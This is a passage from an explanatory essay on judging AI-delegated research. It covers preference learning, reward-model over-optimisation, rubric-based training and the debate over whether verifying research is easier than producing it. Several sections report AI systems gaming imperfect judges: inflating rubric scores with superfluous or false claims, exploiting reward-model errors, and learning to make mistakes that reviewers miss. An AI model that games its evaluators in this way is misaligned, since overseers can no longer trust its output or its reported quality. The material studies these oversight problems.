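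Another remedy is to make the expert liable if the problem persists. This works for a car that still won't start, but poorly for a literature review, whose errors may mislead people for years without anyone tracing the damage back to the review.

### Delegating open-ended questions

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, described in 2019 how the same difficulty affects AI. His example was a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Suppose the person can consult many experts, but these experts care only about the score the person gives their answers, which might be a payment for a human expert or a training reward for a machine. The question is whether the person can arrange things so that these experts are as helpful as experts who really care.

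The results of some tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can see who won a game of Go or whether a company's revenue went up. Stuhlmüller contrasts these tasks with open-ended ones, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will help a particular reader, where much of the work is figuring out what a good result would be.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of the talk, gives two reasons why a client can't easily check an expert's answer. The results may take years to appear and be hard to interpret when they do. The reasoning is also hard to check, because the client hired the expert for knowledge the client lacks. The expert's goals may also differ slightly from the client's. For example, people who fund cancer research want to rule out dead ends quickly, but the researchers they pay also want to publish papers and look impressive.

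Stuhlmüller assumed only that the experts maximise a score, and admitted that one would eventually have to assume more about them. The assumption is harsh on human researchers, many of whom do careful work for clients who would never notice the difference. But it shows how much the quality of the work depends on the client's judgement when nothing else maintains it.

He proposed factored evaluation as a solution, in which people judge a hard question by splitting it into easier ones until they reach answers they can check directly. For example, a layperson who can't say whether the benefits of eye surgery outweigh its risks can still read ten online discussions and see which of two summaries is more accurate.

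Ought tried this with a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge had not read the article and had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Two people who had read it gave opposing answers, one trying to be accurate and the other trying to mislead. The judge passed smaller questions to other judges, who could split them further. One branch ended with a choice between two sets of quotations about a television programme whose presenters had built a small boat from the material. The better set included the presenters' doubts that the material would work for a ship.

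This demonstration used a question with a known answer and did not test how often the method succeeds. The method also requires a lot of judging. If each question splits into three and it takes four rounds of splitting to reach something checkable, judges have 81 answers to check. They can save time by following only the branches that seem decisive, but then they have to know which branches those are.

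### Reviewers are already short of time

Academic journals show what happens when papers become easier to write but the number of reviewers doesn't grow. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, all editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, analysed its 6,957 initial submissions since 2021. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before, and papers with AI-assisted writing accounted for the increase. The editors used a detection program called Pangram to estimate how heavily each abstract relied on AI. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

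| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without outside review | Invited to revise | Submissions per invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 8 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 18 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 32 |

The last column is the journal's equivalent of the hours of judging per good result. Editors handled about 32 heavily AI-written papers for each one they thought worth revising, compared with eight for papers that used little or no AI. Rejecting the weakest papers before outside review saved reviewers much of this work, but the editors still had to screen them. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, yet some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI has made papers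 easier to write but increased the total work of evaluating them.

The gap in the table is probably somewhat too large. Of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that went to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because many were recent. If those papers do as well as the others that reached reviewers, the invitation rate will rise from 3.2% to nearly 5%. The figures also don't prove that AI makes papers worse. When the editors compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the decision, so authors with weaker papers may use AI more. The editors have to read those papers whatever the cause. All of these figures measure quality by the editors' decisions, and there is no ground truth to check those decisions against.

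*In defense of more and better AI in the production and review of research* (Thiel, 2026) offers other readings of the journal's data. Thiel argues that AI is not the root of every problem in academic life and that, used well, it could bring new ideas to light faster.

Reviewers have also begun to use AI to save time. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI use. Reviews with more AI writing discuss theory more and data less than other reviews of the same paper. If many reviewers neglect the data in this way, adding more reviewers will not solve the problem. So far the journal's editors have found little evidence that such reviews change their decisions.

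AI companies may face the same shortage inside their own research departments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers can widen this gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions per day than people can review. They can also narrow it by taking over routine work, which gives people more time to review. But people may spend that time on something else, and a company may decide that review costs too much even when it has the staff.

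Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how much time researchers spend on oversight and later check what proportion of AI-generated work turned out to have defects under each level of review. For work that passed review, that proportion would be a real-world estimate of the bad share of accepted work in the formula above, though it would miss defects that nobody ever finds.

The shortage of judges also skews measurements of what AI systems can do. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, because they have to grade every task again for each new model. If grading one attempt takes an expert 5% of the time needed to do the task, grading twenty attempts takes as long as doing it. Benchmarks therefore tend to leave out fuzzy tasks, and high scores may overstate how well AI systems handle long projects that contain many of them. One way to speed up grading is to give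 an AI system a task that an engineer has just completed, and have the same engineer grade the attempt while the difficulties are still fresh. This helps less with exploratory research, where two people who start from the same point may reasonably end up working on different questions.

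## How is an AI trained on work that people can judge but not define?

Training a model takes far more judgments than people have time to make, because a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use that model for most of the judging.

### Learning from human preferences

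Suppose a company wants a language model to write better summaries of research papers. Nobody can define a good summary, but most researchers can read two and say which is better. Training then goes as follows:

1. The language model writes two summaries of the same paper.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a reward model, which gives each summary a score, so that the scores predict the choices.
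4. They train the language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.
5. The summaries are now different, so the developers collect choices between new ones, update the reward model and continue.

A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of summaries A and B. If the scores are equal, a person is equally likely to choose either summary. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the chance that a person prefers A is 75%, and if it is 2.2 higher, the chance is 90%. To fit the reward model, the developers adjust it until these predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible.

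Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every summary's score would change nothing. The reward model can learn that one summary is better than another, but not that either is good enough to use. It resembles Minsky's device for comparing attempts in this respect. The reward model's choices are always transitive, as Minsky required, because it gives each output a single number. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can match those preferences exactly.

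### A backflip that nobody specified

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They studied tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They saw no clear way to write a formula that would reward a backflip, so they trained the robot by watching pairs of video clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picking the better one in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

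They also tried the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the learning system. The people giving feedback were mostly contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task and usually took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the system improved at most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

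Repeating the loop was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start, the reward model captured only part of what makes play good. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

The backflip example shows that an AI can be trained without a task specification. But anyone can recognise a backflip in a two-second clip, and few research results are that easy to judge.

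### Random errors and shared ones

People make mistakes when they compare outputs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their raters answered at random 10% of the time, and the training worked anyway. The table shows why random mistakes do so little harm by giving the chance that a majority of judges picks the better of two drafts.

| Number of judges | Each judge independently picks the better draft 60% of the time | A shared bias makes 60% of judges prefer the worse draft |
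|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Developers can collect one judgment on each of many pairs instead of showing every pair to 101 people. The reward model learns what the preferred drafts have in common, which averages out random mistakes in a similar way.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and its scores counted as true quality. In one version, random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still followed much the same pattern as those trained on perfect labels. More comparisons led to better results, but returns diminished quickly. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were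 exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

The errors in this experiment were independent by design. If instead 60% of judges prefer the worse kind of draft, a well-fitted reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher, and training will produce more of it. More comparisons will only make this wrong estimate more precise. For instance, if reviewers overrate fluent papers, the language model will learn to write fluently whether or not its results are sound.

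### When training goes on too long

A reward model makes mistakes even if the people it learned from do not, because it was trained on only a sample of possible outputs. The AI is then trained to produce outputs that score highly, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If this training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called reward-model over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

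Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they too used a large reward model in place of people, and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers without random errors. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

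One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gold score then followed the formula

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain α*d* grows steadily, but the damage β*d*² starts small and eventually overtakes it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores.

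Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same variance. Then average quality rises by only half a point for each extra point of score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the reward models were making other kinds of mistakes.

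Developers can respond by stopping early. According to Aouad and colleagues, *d*² should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since pushing harder risks over-optimisation. But these researchers could see the peak because they had a gold score, which someone training a model to do research lacks, so that person needs another way to notice that the work is getting worse.

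### Training on research plans

In 2025, several groups began training models with rubrics written separately for each question. A judge model checks an answer against each item in the rubric, and the results add up to a reward. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long, cited answers, the judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and some items carry more weight than others. If a rubric for a medical question has items worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that fully satisfies the first, half satisfies the second and misses the third earns 6.5 out of 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with such rubrics clearly outperformed training on a single overall rating.

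A rubric is a partial specification, but people don't have to write it in advance. A model can extract it from finished work that people have already judged to be good, so the training still relies on their judgment.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. One language model extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, and another cut each rubric to ten items. The 30-billion-parameter model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric. The grader was too lenient at first, so the researchers prompted it to list the plan's weaknesses before grading any items, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of stronger models.

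Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, and the work took 225 hours.

| Question | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan addresses the requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results if carried out? | 73.4% |
| Which is a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
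| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' predictions about results are untested. The low marks for feasibility suggest that the model had learned to write more complicated plans. Its grader did little to discourage this because it was poor at judging cost and effort.

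Goel and colleagues also saw over-optimisation. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model not used in training began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. A stronger model's scores can serve as the gold score in this way, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use and would need human experts.

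In a side experiment with a smaller model, learning from judgments worked much better than learning from examples. Before training, the model's plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items. Training it to imitate solutions summarised from the papers reduced this to 3.4%, while training against rubrics raised it to 29.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the summaries were vague and satisfied only 24.1% of the items.

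A rubric extracted from a paper can also reward a model for rephrasing the question, if the question and the rubric come from the same part of the paper. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from each paper's goal and background, and its criteria from the method and experiments. This reduced the share of criteria leaked by the question to 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in earlier datasets. Models trained on the new data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for models trained on an existing set of science rubrics.

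AI judges can also learn from how researchers respond to papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on signals such as citations, so nobody has to define scientific taste. Given two papers, the judge writes its own criteria and reasons about them before predicting which will have more impact. It beat strong language models at this task, and its skill carried over to later papers and unseen fields. But citations are a proxy, so the judge will also learn any bias in what researchers choose to cite.

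### What rubrics leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and distinguished two ways rubric scores can mislead. The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may be incomplete.

To detect grading mistakes, the researchers compared the grader's decisions with those of three stronger models. On medical questions, the share of newly earned points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Typical mistakes were giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement and accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic.

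A strong grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

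Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubric's points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong. The models therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. No human experts compared the answers, so the experiment shows mainly that judges with a rubric and judges without one can reach opposite conclusions. The drop in factual correctness is a good reason to side with the judges who had no rubric.

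One remedy is to keep changing the criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write short stories. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion and gave it half the weight until they added the next one.

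They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, even as the stories kept improving on that criterion. Progress continued past 1,000 steps with changing criteria, but stopped within a few hundred with a fixed rubric and ordinary scores.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those from the trained model 70.5% of the time. Much of the improvement came from using comparisons. An AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 57.5% of the time when the grader used in training scored stories against a fixed rubric, 69.6% when that grader compared stories using a fixed rubric, and 73.9% when it compared stories and the criteria changed. Motwani and colleagues propose extending the method to long research tasks but have not yet done so.

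### Will training on checkable tasks be enough?

A rival view is that developers don't need to train on fuzzy tasks, because a model trained on enough checkable tasks will get better at fuzzy ones too. Bowkis and colleagues trace this idea to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and predicts that AI will be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. The essay lists five properties that help. People agree on what a good solution is, and checking is fast, can be done for many solutions at once, correlates closely with quality, and can rank one solution above another. For work that people can judge but not define, a reward model can still check many solutions quickly and rank them. But it can't make people agree on what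 is good, and its scores correlate with quality only as closely as the judgments it was trained on.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how skills transfer between the two kinds of task. They took a small model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The conversation score is the percentage of requests on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one, corrected for answer length.

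| Training | Maths score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, with a program checking the answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many fields, with a model checking the answers | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring the answers | 79.2 | 61.2 |

These results give some support to both sides. Training on checkable questions improved conversation a great deal before the improvement levelled off, although part of the gain may come from learning to give an orderly answer at all. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 in conversation. Training on open-ended requests brought much larger gains in conversation and nearly the same gain in maths, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. In this experiment, skills transferred better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones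 than in the other direction.

A second AI judge gave lower scores and found a smaller gap, but ranked the models in the same order. But the reward model and both judges are AI systems, and they may share preferences that people don't have. Yin and colleagues also tested only conversation, which people can judge fairly well.

Skill at one task that people can judge but not define may transfer to another. In a study of research plans by Goel and colleagues, training a model only on medical papers raised its rubric scores on machine-learning goals by 15%. They think their models learned what people generally want from a research plan.

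Bowkis and colleagues think models now write well more because of direct training on similar tasks, using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own work, than because of training on checkable tasks. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, though, training on human approval may teach a model to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

Developers could still train on a related task that is easier to judge. For instance, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. But someone would have to judge those experiments to find out whether the skill had transferred, and people judge them badly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, or improve the judgments themselves, for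 example by having AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge.

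## Is judging research easier than doing it?

Delegating research saves effort only if checking the result takes less work than producing it would have. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, thinks research is easier to check than to produce, as is most other work people do. John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how much they can check. Both drew on computer science, but its theorems have little bearing on work without a precise specification.

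### Puzzles, matches and smartphones

In a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) supported this view with a standard example from computer science, a class of problems called NP. These are yes-or-no questions where, if the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can quickly check. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a very large Sudoku has a solution, but it is easy to check a completed grid.

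Most computer scientists believe that some of these questions have answers that no program can find quickly (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Cook (2024) gives an extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the factors from the product is practically impossible.

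Leike also gives examples from everyday life. Sports spectators can tell who is playing well without being able to play well themselves, and there would be no professional athletes if they couldn't tell. People know which smartphone they prefer, although they couldn't build one. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* adds that companies can't spend as long assessing employees as the employees spend working, so promotions would be more or less random if assessment weren't easier than the job.

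The essay also gives examples where judging is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what the products contain, and many of them are poor. Signing one's own name is also easier than telling whether a signature is genuine.

Leike claims in an essay that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike says that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Reviewers agree with each other well above chance, so Leike infers that their reviews are informative. However, reviewers could also agree because they share a bias. Leike also claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

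The essay also points out that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find the solution for itself. That would be bad news, but it might still be true. It reports that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress, as one would expect if such work is hard to judge.

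### What makes work easy to check

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places tasks on a range from easier to check than to do to harder to check than to do. Engineers took years to build Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

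Research papers do badly on most of Wei's five conditions for easy verification. Experts often disagree about what makes a paper good, a reviewer needs hours for each paper and can read only one at a time, and it is uncertain how closely the reviewer's verdict matches the paper's quality. The remaining condition, that judges can rank solutions, is easier to meet, because someone who has read two papers can usually say which is better. Even if research is much easier to judge than to produce, judging it may still be too slow for the kind of training Wei has in mind.

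Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a computer can check thousands of programs with a good set of tests. The preparation is worthwhile when there are many attempts at the same problem. If a research question needs answering only once, writing the key may take as much work as answering the question.

### A program that halts

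In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that the argument from NP relies on a biased set of examples. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is hardly surprising that checking is easier than solving for those problems.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. A beginner can do this by writing a program that prints "hello" and ends. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. The task is well defined in McCarthy's sense, because running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. Until then, however, someone waiting for it to stop can't tell whether it needs more time or will run forever.

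Commenters objected that Wentworth was comparing writing one easy program with checking every possible program. One suggested a better example, which is Cook's example in reverse. Anyone can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm this. If the sender includes the two primes, the receiver can confirm it almost at once, so the difficulty of checking the number depends on what comes with it.

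### Sending work back

Judges can refuse work they can't check and ask for a version they can. One commenter on Wentworth's post would send back a program if it wasn't clear whether it halted. A program without loops or recursion obviously halts. Another comment compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for more sand instead of getting a better ruler. A laboratory head can likewise ask an AI system for its data and code, or for a simpler experiment.

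This is good advice, but a judge who follows it will reject some good work because it is hard to check, and in research there may be no simpler version to ask for. For example, a historian whose only source is a damaged archive can't go back and get a cleaner one.

Judges also have to recognise when they can't check the work. A comment on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, distinguishes outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that a reviewer confidently accepts because they missed a problem. Only an unsure reviewer has a reason to ask for an explanation. The commenter thinks good reviewers rarely make confident mistakes, but how often they do is an empirical question, and such mistakes are the main problem on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

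Judges can also get help finding flaws. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* notes that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a particular hole once somebody has pointed it out. Leike's plans for AI assistance rely on this difference. Another commenter was puzzled about how it could be enough, since fixing reported flaws never establishes that none are left. Pointing to one error proves that a paper is flawed, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has no errors. Choosing the best of forty drafts doesn't require such a proof, but deciding whether an AI system is safe requires something much closer to it.

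One participant in the same thread argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that under a similar rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. Low standards partly explain why reviewing looks easy, but raising them would make writing harder too, and neither remark shows which task would get harder faster.

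### Refrigerators and sore necks

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers things he has bought, including a refrigerator, a keyboard and a desk. He believes that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a problem that had made his life worse without his noticing and would have been worth the cost of fixing. Buyers don't know to look for such problems, so manufacturers gain little by fixing them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get bad work for the same reason. He presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, lead author of the backflip study, though some commenters thought he had misdescribed Christiano's view.

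Other commenters observed that anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make either. Wentworth replied, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that some properties of a product or a piece of research are easy to check, but they seldom include everything that matters. For example, he has often sat at a desk where the screen was at a bad angle, adjusted his neck without noticing, and had to work out later why it hurt.

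One reply to Wentworth is that his opponents claim only that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if checking is hard. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden defects are relevant only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them, and for almost everyone it isn't.

The reply holds for refrigerators and for much research. Another commenter lists ideas that looked good until people had spent enormous effort on them, such as zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. The problems sometimes took decades to find. But the people who developed these ideas did the work themselves and still didn't find the problems in time. The list shows that some research is hard to judge, but it isn't evidence that delegating research makes it harder to judge.

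The weaker claim is also less useful. If a study takes 1,000 hours to do and 500 to check, checking is easier, but someone who works 2,000 hours a year can check only four studies. People who do the work themselves also avoid some defects that they would miss in someone else's report. A chemist who ran a reaction remembers that the heating failed, while a reader may see only the final yield. People doing the work can also keep to methods they understand, whereas a checker has to deal with whatever methods the other person chose. One commenter says this is why writing code can be easier than validating someone else's.

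Comparing delegated work with one's own also leaves out the option of acting on neither. A household needs a refrigerator, so it may reasonably buy an imperfect one, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model based on a safety study can wait. If the study has a defect that the company's own staff would also have missed, the defect is not a reason to avoid delegating the study, but it is still a reason not to rely on the study's results. Wentworth makes the related point in the comments that a single property can block the outsourcing of alignment if it is both necessary for survival and hard to verify.

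### Problems that nobody has written down

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most real-world problems are outside NP, including choosing a refrigerator. To put that problem in NP, the shopper would have to write a formula that a computer could satisfy exactly when a given refrigerator was the best one by the shopper's own long-term values. The commenter has no idea how to write such a formula. A mathematical proof from an AI system that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help either, because the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values.

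Another commenter replied that "outside NP" is misleading because it suggests that the problem needs too much computing power. Some formal problems do, such as counting all the ways of making a long logical formula true. Computer scientists believe this problem is outside NP, but they can easily describe how to solve it, which is to try every combination of true and false values and count the ones that work. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the method is clear but hopelessly slow.

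A shopper choosing a refrigerator has no specification, meaning a function that scores how well each refrigerator suits them. If they could write one that ran quickly, a computer could easily solve the problem by scoring every model and picking the highest. Without one, nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing.

Complexity theory measures how much work it takes to solve a problem once someone has defined exactly what counts as a solution, so its theorems can't settle whether work can be judged without that definition. Neither P ≠ NP nor the halting problem shows whether a thesis chapter is easier to judge than to write. The examples from sport, shopping and academic life are less rigorous evidence. Leike concedes that they don't imply that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, though he thinks they strongly suggest it is.

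The analogy still fails if the judge serves as the specification, because that changes the task from writing a good chapter to writing one that a particular supervisor accepts after reading it for two hours. The new task is much more precise, and checking a solution takes two hours by definition. But how quickly the supervisor reaches a verdict has no bearing on whether the verdict is right.

### Checking one short paper

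Some parts of a paper are easier to check than others. A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of a biology paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for misused statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell reliably whether its main result is correct.

An invented example can illustrate the checks in detail. A short paper describes an experiment in which 80 students read a passage about the heart. Half of them, chosen at random, then drew a diagram of what they had read, while the other half reread the passage. On a 20-question test, the students who drew averaged 14.2 and those who reread averaged 12.6, with a standard deviation of 3.5 in each group. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 4% of the time if drawing had no effect. The authors conclude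 that drawing helps students learn.

| Effort | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| One hour, with only the paper | Whether the design makes sense, whether the numbers are consistent, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence |
| One week, with the data, code and test questions | Whether the analysis gives the reported result, whether the authors left anything out, whether the test was fair, and how the result compares with earlier studies |
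| Repeating the study | Whether the difference was luck, and whether it appears with other students and teachers |

The reader can recalculate the *p*-value within the hour. The standard error of the difference is 3.5 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 0.78 points. The difference of 1.6 points is about two standard errors, which is consistent with a *p*-value of 0.04. The same figures show that the true benefit could plausibly be anything from almost zero to just over three points. The reader can also see that one passage and one test are weak evidence for a claim about learning in general.

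During the week, the reader opens the data file and finds 84 students, including four the authors left out, who never finished their diagrams and scored 10 on average. If the reader puts them back, the drawing group's average drops to 13.8 and the *p*-value rises to about 0.12. The test also favours students who have just drawn the heart, because half of its questions are about where the heart's parts are. The reader can recognise both faults without a specification, and might never have thought of unfinished diagrams before seeing the file.

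Repeating the study is harder than doing it the first time. Even if drawing really adds 1.6 points, another experiment with 80 students would have only about an even chance of producing a *p*-value below 0.05. For an 80% chance, the reader would need about 150 students, nearly twice as many as the original study had.

Some of these checks can take less time when an AI system does the research. The system can provide its data and code with every paper, which shortens the week of checking, and a small computer experiment may take only a night to repeat. The classroom study would still need its 150 students. It would also need a new test, because the old one would again favour the students who drew.

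## How well do experts judge research?

Agreement between experts is much easier to measure than their accuracy. Measuring agreement only requires comparing two reviewers' verdicts on the same paper, but checking whether either verdict was right requires ground truth.

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two pieces of work with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

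*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Judges who are right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of pairs. Judges who are right 62% of the time will agree on 53%, close to the 50% expected from coin-tossing, yet a large panel of them would do well. Unfortunately, judges who are right only 38% of the time would also agree on 53% of pairs.

### Agreement about research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research, and how well AI models predict their preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part, four per question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

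The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and keeping only confident preferences. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the nine-point rise among confident researchers could be due to chance.

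To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if the researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They included pairs of proposals for different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these preferences. For many pairs, no other suitable researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%.

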